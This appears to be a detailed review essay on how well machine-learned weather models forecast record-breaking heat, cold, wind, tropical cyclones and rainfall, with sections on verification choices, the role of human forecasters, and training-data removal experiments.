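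HRES had a much lower error on records than the average of the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues say this is because a single run does not shrink towards the mean. They report that HRES was above the ensemble mean in more than 80% of record cases. By the reasoning above, if HRES were just one more plausible outcome, it would be above the mean only about half the time. It must also have differed systematically from the ensemble, perhaps through its finer resolution or its starting state.

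The study covers one variable and one year. It states that its results do not rule out problems beyond the training data, but show that any such problems do not yet make the learned ensembles worse than the IFS ensemble at forecasting record heat.

### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage lasts as records fall by wider margins. They compared the IFS ensemble with four learned ensembles (WeatherNext 2, the small version of GenCast, and the research models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast) at lead times of two to ten days. They raised the threshold in steps of d, which measures record depth in local standard deviations beyond the old record.

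When verified against ERA5, all four models beat the IFS ensemble with the threshold set at the record, for both heat and cold and at every lead time. The table shows the range of improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS across the four models.

| Type of record and lead time | At the old record | At a depth of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
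| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

A ceiling should make learned models perform relatively worse as the margin grows, but for heat they performed relatively better. For cold, three of the four did less well at larger margins but still outperformed the IFS ensemble at a lead time of two days.

The heat result is weaker than it looks because only 28 of the 5,129 heat records in the sample reached a depth of 2. One heatwave can produce several of these records, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

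Most of the improvement also came from days without a record. With the old record as the threshold and forecasts made two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was set and the IFS ensemble had given one too high a probability. On the heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's, and 18% worse at a depth of 2. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, and scoring only observed records favours an ensemble that forecasts too many of them. Still, these figures give little evidence that WeatherNext 2 would have given better warning of the deepest heat records. The evidence is stronger for cold records, where WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.38 K at a depth of 2, compared with 0.74 K for the IFS ensemble.

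Wind is harder for the learned models. Two days ahead, three of them improved on the IFS ensemble by 16–19% at the old record, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. At ten days and a depth of 2, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the IFS ensemble on threshold-weighted CRPS. The winds are averaged over grid cells 1.5 degrees wide, so the test does not cover gusts or the small cores of storms.

The two October studies seem to disagree about the IFS ensemble. Wessel and colleagues find that it forecasts too few heat records, with a ratio of observed to forecast records of 1.48. Van Velthoven and colleagues find that it forecasts far too many deep ones, but their ratio of 8.31 is of forecast to observed records. Wessel's figure, expressed the same way, is 0.68.

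The gap between 0.68 and 8.31 remains, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.68 is for any heat record, with HRES-fc0 as the truth. The 8.31 is for a depth of 2 in ERA5, where the denominator is very small because only 28 cases were observed. An ensemble can give too little probability to ordinary records and too much to very deep ones, especially where its model runs warmer than ERA5. The grids also differ, and over land HRES-fc0 has more heat records than ERA5 on Wessel's quarter-degree grid but fewer on Van Velthoven's coarser one.

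### How the choice of truth changes the ranking

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 come from different versions of ECMWF's model, and they differ in which cases they show as records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 were in both.

To see how much this matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the deterministic models' 2020 forecasts. They kept the forecasts and the record events fixed and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts on records identified in ERA5.

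| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (K) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (K) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat, HRES is the worst of the four when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0. The ranking also reverses over all days, and when only cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a heat record are compared. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored each kind of model against its own reference. This corresponds to comparing 0.87 K for HRES with about 1.4 K for the others, which puts HRES well ahead.

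Neither reference is neutral, because the learned models in this table were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, while HRES-fc0 comes from the same model as HRES. Zhang and colleagues' check against a single reference was fairer to the learned models, but it again relied on HRES-fc0, and HRES also performed best there. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used a coarser grid and do not claim to have replicated the original test.

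The ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, when it is night over most land, but the learned models kept their lead at 84 hours, when it is mostly day. In Van Velthoven's comparison, the three models that start from ERA5 generally scored worse than the IFS ensemble on ordinary heat records when HRES-fc0 was the reference, although they mostly regained the lead on more extreme records.

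Weather station readings are a more independent test, although both analyses use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the learned ensembles' lead on heat is more than a side effect of the reference data. Local records are still hard to forecast. Of the station records, 50–52% were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

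### Recalibrating the deterministic models

A model may forecast values that are too mild and still rank the days correctly. If a forecast of 38 °C has usually preceded 41 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue the right warning. Gneiting and colleagues built a score on this idea, the potential CRPS. For each model, a statistical procedure uses the forecasts and outcomes from the test period to find the best probabilities to attach to each forecast value, with the only constraint that a higher forecast must not lead to a lower distribution of outcomes. The CRPS of those probabilities is the model's score. GraphCast beat HRES overall on 2020 weather by this measure.

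Tobias Biegert and colleagues extended the method to extremes in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* by replacing the ordinary CRPS with the threshold-weighted version. They scored every model against ERA5 and included pressure and rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues had not tested. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

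This shows that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about records, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling. The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that forecast 40.5 °C before every 43 °C day and 41 °C before every 46 °C day would not be penalised, even though it had the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues describe. Only a hard cap, with the same forecast for both days, would make the score worse.

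The method also uses the test year's own outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts, which no forecaster can do in advance. In real use, it can assign probability only to values that occurred in its training period. If that period is part of the archive that defines the records, the method gives every new record a probability of zero, whichever model it corrects. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this. When they fitted the method to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but not all of the potential skill carried over, and the shortfall generally grew for more extreme thresholds. Extracting the information about records would require a correction that can extrapolate.

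A deterministic model can also produce probabilities if it is run many times from slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO. They disturbed the starting state in four ways and made 50 forecasts with each. The ensembles narrowed the gap to the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS but did not close it, even though the forecasts were scored against ERA5. The choice of model mattered more than the type of disturbance. The gap probably remained because a network trained on squared error still averages at each step, whatever its starting state. Scoring therefore does not fully explain the deterministic models' weakness, and making them probabilistic seems to require a different kind of training.

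### Which findings about records survive

The most direct re-examination of the original test is *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), by Biegert and three colleagues, apparently including Zhongwei Zhang. It compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, starting all the forecasts from the same analyses and checking them against those analyses. When only observed records counted, HRES was generally the best for all three variables at all lead times. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, Aurora was generally the best. Biegert and colleagues summarise the learned models' errors as mostly missed records and those of HRES as mostly false alarms.

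Even if this view is right, deterministic learned models forecast too few records and make them too mild, and anyone who applies a warning threshold directly to their output will miss events. HRES's advantage on observed wind records also holds, since Van Velthoven and colleagues found it with every combination of reference data and at every lead time. But where HRES and a learned model had both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the lower error against ERA5.

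The critics have the most trouble explaining why HRES leads at short range, where averaging should do least harm. In the 2022 comparison, HRES was still the best at short lead times after every model had received the same recalibration. It may have more information about imminent records, or its scores may benefit from being measured against an analysis made with its own model. Testing the deterministic models on station records could help to separate these explanations.

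The ranking on temperature holds when forecasts are scored against ECMWF's analysis but not against ERA5, so it can't support a general claim about physics-based models. Errors do grow with the margin by which a record is broken, but a perfect mean forecast would show the same growth. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble, but for heat and cold at the record itself, learned ensembles have so far usually done better than the IFS ensemble.

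Because the records in these tests are local, none of this shows that learned models can forecast weather beyond everything in their training data.

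## The view that forecasters' unwritten knowledge is still needed

In many weather services, a forecaster checks the models' output, called guidance, before issuing a forecast. Some forecasters, and some researchers who study them, think this check will stay necessary however good the models become. They argue that experienced people notice errors through skills that nobody can fully write down. Forecasters first made this argument about physics-based models, decades before learned weather models existed.

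### What forecasters know

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands of strangers but usually can't say how they do it.

A forecaster may know that fog stays in one valley for hours after models predict it will clear, or that a certain model moves cold fronts too fast. Sometimes a chart looks wrong to a forecaster who can't yet say why. Only this last kind of knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's strict sense. The facts about the valley and the fronts may be unwritten only because nobody has asked for them, and a programmer could build them into a system once a forecaster had explained them.

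The sociologist Phaedra Daipha spent years observing an office of the US National Weather Service (NWS) for *Masters of Uncertainty* (Daipha, 2015). Each shift began with a briefing at the outgoing forecaster's screens, which could turn into a long discussion of the models' biases or of similar weather in the past. One forecaster expected severe storms because cold air was due to arrive high above the region. But the cold air might arrive too late, and storms already under way to the south-west might stabilise the air first. He kept the severe storms in the forecast and told his successor what could prove him wrong. He named all these factors but didn't explain how he had weighed them.

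Forecasters in the office also saved their preferred sets of charts on the workstations, where colleagues could open them. Many had picked up their preferences at a university or an earlier office. One forecaster who came in to help when severe weather threatened loaded a colleague's radar display because he liked its layout. These saved displays show which charts an experienced forecaster uses, but not how the forecaster interprets them.

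*Minding the Weather* (Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues, 2023) brings together research on the psychology of expert forecasters. In a review, McCarthy writes that the book shows experience makes forecasters proficient but does not by itself make them experts. Experts remember many past successes and failures, and they often think about the weather in more abstract terms. Forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb develop more slowly.

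Steven Ramsdale of the UK's Met Office describes a similar skill in *Towards a Future Forecast Process* (2024). He writes that forecasters become so good at recognising weather regimes that they can identify the likely hazards without looking at all the data. But he adds that when they have too much information and too little time, they may fall back on familiar sources instead of the most useful ones.

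Some of what forecasters pass on may be custom rather than skill. For *Authors of the Storm*, Fine (2007) did fieldwork at the Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma and several other National Weather Service offices. He found that an office's social life and culture often shape its forecasts as much as the approaching weather does.

### The argument for keeping forecasters

The argument has three premises:

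1. Guidance sometimes fails in ways that its scores don't show.
2. Some forecasters can tell when this is happening.
3. Nobody can write everything these forecasters use into a system.

If all three are true, a weather service that removes its forecasters also removes a safeguard.

There is good evidence that scores can hide failures. In 1976, Leonard Snellman, chief of scientific services in the NWS's Western Region, compared forecasters with automated guidance at 16 airports. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) reports that forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the cases of cloud below 1,000 feet, and the guidance only 11%. The official scoring method rated the two about equal, although low cloud matters most to pilots. The percentages don't count false alarms, however, so they favour whoever predicts low cloud more often.

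It is harder to show that forecasters can recognise a model's failure in time. They may also reject good guidance, so a weather service has to count the forecasts they make worse as well as those they improve. According to the publisher's summary of Daipha's book, forecasters judge their own accuracy better than doctors or stockbrokers do, because they find out almost at once whether they were right. They get this feedback much less often for rare events.

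A forecaster's experience, like a model's training data, is a record of past weather, and in most respects a smaller one. GraphCast trained on 39 years of global weather, while a forecaster may have spent 30 years in two or three offices. When an event has no precedent (a "gray swan"), a forecaster has no memory of a similar case and has to rely on an understanding of the physics and on the latest observations, which may show that a model's forecast is already wrong.

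Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) write in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* that people may have to step in when an event lies outside an AI system's training data. They add that forecasters need to stay expert at analysing current conditions so that they can recognise unrealistic output. They did not test these judgements.

People also guard against simpler breakdowns, such as equipment faults. In the office Daipha studied, every shift's log listed at least two, and about twice as many in hazardous weather.

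### Who holds the knowledge today

The Met Office's Expert Weather Hub, a team of experienced meteorologists, advises on changes to model output. The Met Office also places forecasters with air traffic controllers, with the agency that runs England's main roads and at military bases. In one of its examples, unexpected cloud during the day keeps temperatures down and leads to fog at night, so the forecaster adjusts the forecast. Its meteorologists also use equations developed over decades to decide whether fog will form or rain will turn to snow, so that part of their expertise is already written down.

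Chris Scott heads meteorology at Pelmorex, a private Canadian forecaster that has trained its own global learned model. He expects AI to change forecasters' jobs but not eliminate them. Scott (2026), in *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting — but it won’t solve the weather*, points out that the atmosphere is chaotic, so forecasts will always involve probabilities. This is true, but it doesn't show that a person can judge those probabilities better than an ensemble. Scott and the Met Office both speak for employers of forecasters, so their confidence in the profession is weak evidence.

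### The case for automation

The simplest argument for automation is that computer guidance improves faster than people do. When computer forecasts appeared in the late 1950s, many experienced forecasters said they would never be any good. Snellman, himself a defender of forecasters, wrote that history had proved these skeptics wrong. He estimated that guidance started out worse than unaided forecasters but was 10–20% better by 1977. Forecasters who worked with the guidance still improved on it by about 10%. But a better model can reach every office at once, while each new forecaster has to build up experience from the beginning and takes it with them when they retire.

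Statistical correction has also taken over much of what once looked like personal knowledge. The guidance that Snellman tested used a method called model output statistics (MOS). For each weather station, statisticians compare a model's past forecasts with the weather that followed and fit an equation such as

T = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where T is the temperature at the station, x₁, x₂ and so on are values taken from the model's forecast, and a, b₁, b₂ and so on are the numbers that make the past errors smallest. Suppose a model is usually 3 °C too warm in a certain valley on clear, calm nights. An experienced local forecaster knows to take off three degrees. If x₂ is 1 on such nights and 0 on all others, the fitted value of b₂ will be about −3, and the equation will make the same correction.

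The statisticians derived their equation from the same outcomes that taught the forecaster about the valley, so the forecaster didn't have to put that knowledge into words. Computers have since learned to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge, in much the same way. Machines may therefore be able to learn tacit knowledge, and this is the most serious objection to the third premise.

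Even forecasters' decisions can serve as training data. Ramsdale describes research that applies machine learning to an archive of severe weather warnings, together with coarse weather data. The system would suggest which places and times need attention, though a person would still make the final decision.

Statistical correction needs many past cases, and there are few for rare events. It also assumes that the model will keep making the same errors. If an upgrade removes the model's warm bias in the valley, the equation will keep subtracting three degrees until someone refits it. If forecasters still have knowledge that no correction can capture, it is most likely to concern unusual weather and recent changes.

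Private companies have already changed how forecasters work. Stuart and colleagues describe a system at The Weather Channel in which forecasters draw areas on a map and set rules for adjusting the forecast inside them. Software applies the rules whenever someone requests a forecast. They also cite a 2015 prediction by Rose and colleagues that forecasting might be completely automated within 10 to 20 years, or between 2025 and 2035.

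### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Automation may also weaken the skill forecasters need to catch its failures. Snellman warned of this at a meeting of the American Meteorological Society in January 1977. He said a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly, and he complained that forecasters were turning into "communicators".

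Snellman wanted more and better automation, and he objected mainly to how managers planned to use it. Some managers wanted forecasters to work only on the first few hours of a forecast and let the computer guidance stand for the rest. Forecasters could expect criticism if they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but they seldom got praise if they were right, so it was safer to copy it. Snellman also doubted that people who left the forecasts on ordinary days to the computer could perform in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who play important games without ever practising.

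Some forecasters were already concerned about their future role in 1969, which was partly why Snellman's division published *The Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970s* that year. Snellman also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a British pioneer of computer forecasting, who regretted that daily discussions of the weather map had stopped and wondered whether younger forecasters were gaining the same insight into the atmosphere. If forecasters learn from one another in front of the charts, as Daipha's briefings suggest, they lose a way of learning when those discussions stop.

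Snellman's evidence for a decline was weak. The national centre's 30-hour charts improved quickly after 1958, stopped improving after 1969 and were worse by 1974. Snellman thought this was probably partly because forecasters had begun to defer to the computer and partly because the models had improved little since 1966. In Chicago, the quality of forecasts dipped slightly over six years and then recovered. He admitted he needed more information to be confident of the cause.

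Snellman's better evidence came from a competition that began in December 1975, when the Western Region started sending its offices a weekly ranking based on how much their rain probabilities improved on those from MOS, as measured by the Brier score. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking for several years, but it grew in the first winter of the competition, even for the period furthest ahead. Forecasters could hardly have regained lost expertise within months, so many had probably just stopped using what they knew. But the evidence covers only one winter and has no comparison group. Snellman also credited San Francisco's first place partly to its satellite film loops, which are an advantage in information rather than intuition.

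McCarthy reports similar findings from Project Phoenix, a Canadian experiment described in *Minding the Weather*. Forecasters had come to depend on models so much that their performance suffered, but it improved after new training. McCarthy co-founded the project, so he is not a neutral witness. Stuart and colleagues see a related danger in high-resolution models, whose simulated radar images look so real that a forecaster may accept them as fact.

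### From making forecasts to explaining them

Stuart and colleagues based their article on webinars and panel discussions held in 2019 and 2020, before learned models could match the best global forecasts. They reply to Snellman that more automation need not be the last stage of the disease he described. Forecasters can hand over the tedious work and concentrate on what computers can't do, above all interpreting forecasts and explaining them to the people who must act on them. They think this decision support may become the forecaster's most important role. They quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote in 1993 that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions.

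Before a snowstorm in December 2019, for example, the NWS office in Albany, New York, gave its partners three snowfall totals: the most likely amount, a low figure that the snow had a 90% chance of exceeding, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. A road manager could use them to decide whether to prepare for the likely amount or for something close to the worst case.

To prepare forecasters for this kind of work, Stuart and colleagues recommend that universities and employers review the curriculum at least every ten years or so. They want students to learn programming, statistics, the strengths and weaknesses of AI methods, and how people make decisions, but also to spend more time making forecasts. They recommend that software developers sit with forecasters as they work to see what they need, and that forecasters regularly find out where they improve on the guidance and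 where they don't. Unlike Snellman, who ranked whole offices against one another, they want individual feedback to be private and to have no effect on careers.

They expect forecasters to keep checking observations and correcting models but, as guidance improves, to edit it only for high-impact events. Snellman compared forecasters with athletes to warn against this arrangement. More forecasting at university would give students some practice, but it would do little for someone twenty years into the job.

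## Whether extremes in other regions can stand in for missing ones

Most tests on record-breaking weather, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, count local records. A learned model could forecast such a record correctly either by extrapolation from weaker events or by translocation, using what it learned from equally strong events in other regions. A correct forecast doesn't show which of these the model used, so researchers have to control what it trains on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by deleting strong storms from the archive.

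### Training without strong cyclones

The team used FourCastNet, the early deterministic model of Pathak and colleagues, because it was publicly available and needed relatively little computing power to train, although each training run still took about a week on four specialised chips. They made five versions of the ERA5 archive for 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting values, making 25 in all.

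The researchers judged a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The strictest version of the archive left out every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above on the 1-to-5 wind-speed scale. Another version left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller archive alone would do harm. Two more versions each left out only the strong cyclones of one ocean basin.

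The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours in ERA5. The paper calls them Category 5, although there were more than 20 real Category 5 storms in those years, and many of those do not reach 970 hPa in ERA5. Each network forecast every storm from two start times, one day before and one day after its pressure passed 988 hPa, using 51 slightly different starting states each time.

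| Training archive | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter left out | About the same |
| Strong cyclones left out everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones left out of one basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

When FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones started from the weaker stage, it had some skill on the first day, but then the storms in its forecasts strengthened much more slowly. When it started from the stronger stage, it forecast that the storms would weaken towards the pressures in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

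Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. When the model was trained on the complete archive, almost all of the 255 forecasts had Lee's pressure fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. After strong cyclones were removed from the archive, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

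This is better evidence for a ceiling than the test on records, because all the versions share one design and one training method. Averaging over possible outcomes may weaken every version's forecasts, so it can't explain why only one of them fails so badly. The networks trained without strong cyclones were also as accurate as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the fault.

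The experiment may still exaggerate how hard it is to forecast a storm stronger than any on record. The model had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, while a real gray swan might exceed the strongest known storm by much less.

The way the team removed the storms may also have taught the networks that storms stop deepening near 988 hPa. FourCastNet's final round of training checks forecasts two steps ahead, so the team also had to delete the 12 hours before each state below 988 hPa. The remaining storms near 988 hPa were therefore the ones that did not deepen past it in the next 12 hours, though in nature some do. The design doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having no stronger storms to learn from.

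### One ocean at a time

The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted intensification for all 13 test storms in that basin, from both starting points. For three storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the complete archive. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also predicted intensification in that basin. Both groups were less accurate overall than the networks trained on the complete archive, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The editing had cut off the storms near 988 hPa in these basins too, but the examples from other oceans evidently outweighed this.

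The North Atlantic result is the weaker of the two. The paper's *Supporting Information* (2025) lists only four North Atlantic test storms. The region also had only about 9% of the archive's strong cyclones, compared with 51% for the Western Pacific, so these networks still trained on most of the strong cyclones.

Translocation between oceans could have failed. A global state implicitly contains information about location, such as the shape of the land, so a network could have learned separate rules for each basin.

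Storms outside the tropics did not help, however, even though the strictest archive still held plenty with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Winds in the tropics strengthen markedly as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but further from the equator very low pressure often comes with light winds. Sun and colleagues conclude that a network can learn from events elsewhere only if they are dynamically similar, meaning that the same processes drive them.

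The team also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind around a cyclone is close to gradient-wind balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around the centre and f the factor for the effect of the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre and 20° from the equator, the first term on the right is 0.05 m/s² and the second is 0.0025 m/s², so the pressure surface must rise about 5.4 m per kilometre outwards.

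The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Those in FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The version trained with strong cyclones therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without having learned the relationship between their wind and pressure. So the missing balance can't be the main reason the version trained without them failed, and forcing a network to satisfy the balance might not produce stronger storms.

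### The rain in Dubai

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) looked for translocation in a real event, the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 144 mm in a day at Dubai airport, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm. Sun and colleagues' study appeared in *Science Advances* on 7 October 2026, according to Khaberni's *قبل وقوعها بـ8 أيام.. الذكاء الاصطناعي توقع أمطار دبي الاستثنائية*, an Arabic news report. It quotes Sun's very uncertain estimate that such rain occurs about once in 154 years.

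GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. AIFS also forecast the event well up to eight days ahead. Five days ahead, FuXi had the timing right but forecast only about 25 mm. Its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, so it could exceed the local maximum, and the low five-day figure probably came mostly from smoothing at longer range. Sun and colleagues note that ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately. They did not compare it with the learned models, so the study doesn't show which kind was better.

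The southerly wind and the humidity near Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Together, they carried more moisture northwards than the training data contained for that area. In an invented example where transport is humidity times wind speed, 12 g/kg with 5 m/s gives 60, and 5 g/kg with 15 m/s gives 75. If 12 g/kg and 15 m/s then occur together for the first time, the transport is 180, although neither value is new.

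The training data held many extratropical cyclones elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm. To test whether these mattered, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data for 2008–2017, edited so that such storms never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the rainfall around Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm. The model still forecast the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its accuracy across 72 global forecasts hardly changed. If the original forecast had depended only on Dubai's own history, editing the rain elsewhere should have made no difference.

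The test is good evidence that GraphCast carries what it learns about rain from one region to another. It is weaker evidence of what GraphCast would have done with no strong storms to learn from. The team replaced the heavy rain with false, lower values, so the extra training taught GraphCast that such storms produce no more than 30 mm of rain. Even a model able to extrapolate from weaker storms would have learned this limit. Removing the storms and retraining GraphCast from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the team considered it too expensive.

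As further evidence, the study maps the places whose weather affects GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai, which stretch from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. But the map traces the influence of a forecast's inputs, so it doesn't show which training examples shaped the network. GraphCast uses the same parameters at every location, so training on a storm in Florida can change its forecasts for Dubai even if Florida's current weather has no effect on them. The paper acknowledges that shared parameters may be part of the explanation.

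A similar event in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues examined the five extratropical cyclones of 2020–2023 with the heaviest rain in ERA5, about 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm, although its training data included a storm of the same type with 126 mm. The team attributes at least some of the shortfall to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Even a perfect mean forecast would also look too low for storms chosen because they were the wettest of four years. The same two effects may explain why GraphCast underestimated so many local records in Zhang's test, even where other regions had precedents.

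### Judging similarity before the event

If learned models cope with unprecedented weather mainly through translocation, their ability to forecast a local record depends on whether the training data include a dynamically similar event, at least as strong, from anywhere in the world. A local record would then not be a warning sign by itself. Places with the most extreme weather of a given kind would be at the greatest disadvantage, because no other region can provide a stronger example. Sun and colleagues suggest that regions with short or sparse records, such as parts of Africa, could benefit from translocation, though they have not tested this.

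To apply this rule, a forecaster would have to judge similarity in advance, and they can't do that with the Dubai study's definition. It covers extratropical cyclones between November and April with more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours within 1,500 km of the centre. The 60 mm is the amount that fell on Dubai, which nobody knew beforehand. The team also singled out moisture transport after examining the event, when they already knew that wind, humidity and pressure had each stayed within their usual range.

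A forecaster could instead identify the type of storm from the charts and look up the strongest of its type in the archive, but would still need a forecast of the new storm's strength to compare with it. A learned model with a ceiling on the strength it can predict will give a value within or close to the range of its training data, as FourCastNet did for Hurricane Lee. The search will then turn up plenty of precedents, even if the real storm turns out to be stronger than any of them. A physics-based ensemble would be a safer source for the strength.

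A computer could also measure the distance between the current weather and the nearest case in the archive. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) does this for artificial rainstorms from a network called StormGen, to check that they aren't copies of real ones. For the whole atmosphere, the distance would depend heavily on which of the millions of numbers describing it counted most. It would help a forecaster only if forecasts became less accurate as it grew, which researchers would have to establish over many events.

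Unless a measure of similarity is fixed in advance, translocation can explain almost any result. GraphCast forecast the rain in Dubai, and the explanation is that similar storms had occurred elsewhere. FourCastNet failed on strong tropical cyclones despite training on equally deep storms outside the tropics, and the explanation is that those storms were not similar. GraphCast underestimated the five wettest cyclones although its training data included similar ones, and the explanation is smoothing. Each explanation is plausible and has some support of its own, but a theory that allows all three is very hard to prove wrong.

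The basin experiment is more convincing because the team chose which storms to remove regardless of how well the networks would forecast them. In a comparable test for rain, researchers would specify in advance which unseen events a model should forecast well and which it should miss. Withholding famous events from training, as some researchers propose, would make such tests easier.

### From FourCastNet to current models

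Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limit, since they also learn from examples how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Pedram Hassanzadeh, who co-wrote both studies, made a broader claim in GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026), that a model trained without any gray swans "is unlikely to predict one reliably". The removal experiment directly supports this only for FourCastNet, a 2022 model that uses 20 variables, far fewer than GraphCast.

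FourCastNet's type of network may be unusually bad at extrapolation. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes forecasts of a 2017 storm in California under past, present and future climates, with a physics-based model as the reference. In the future climate, AFNO, the network design FourCastNet uses, lost almost all of the effect of the changed climate within 24 hours. Its successor, SFNO, did even worse. A newer type of network might therefore get further beyond its training data than FourCastNet did, but the cyclone experiment would have to be repeated to show this.

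Probabilistic training may not help, because it only optimizes the probabilities a model gives to outcomes in the archive. If no storm in the archive has a central pressure below 988 hPa, training doesn't penalize the model for giving stronger storms zero probability. The random noise in an ensemble might still produce stronger storms in a few members, and even a small probability of a Category 5 storm would be more useful than FourCastNet's forecasts, which all predicted a weaker one. Testing this would require removing strong storms from the training data of a model such as GenCast.

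Recent tests of probabilistic models don't answer this question. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 tropical cyclones, but withheld no storms from training. After allowing for errors in wind and pressure separately, it found that GenCast and FGN reproduced the relation between a cyclone's strongest wind and its lowest pressure, so one of FourCastNet's faults may not carry over to them. This is an easier test than gradient-wind balance, which has to hold at every distance from the centre. The learned ensembles tested by Wessel and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues did well on record heat, but those records were local, so translocation could account for the ensembles' success.

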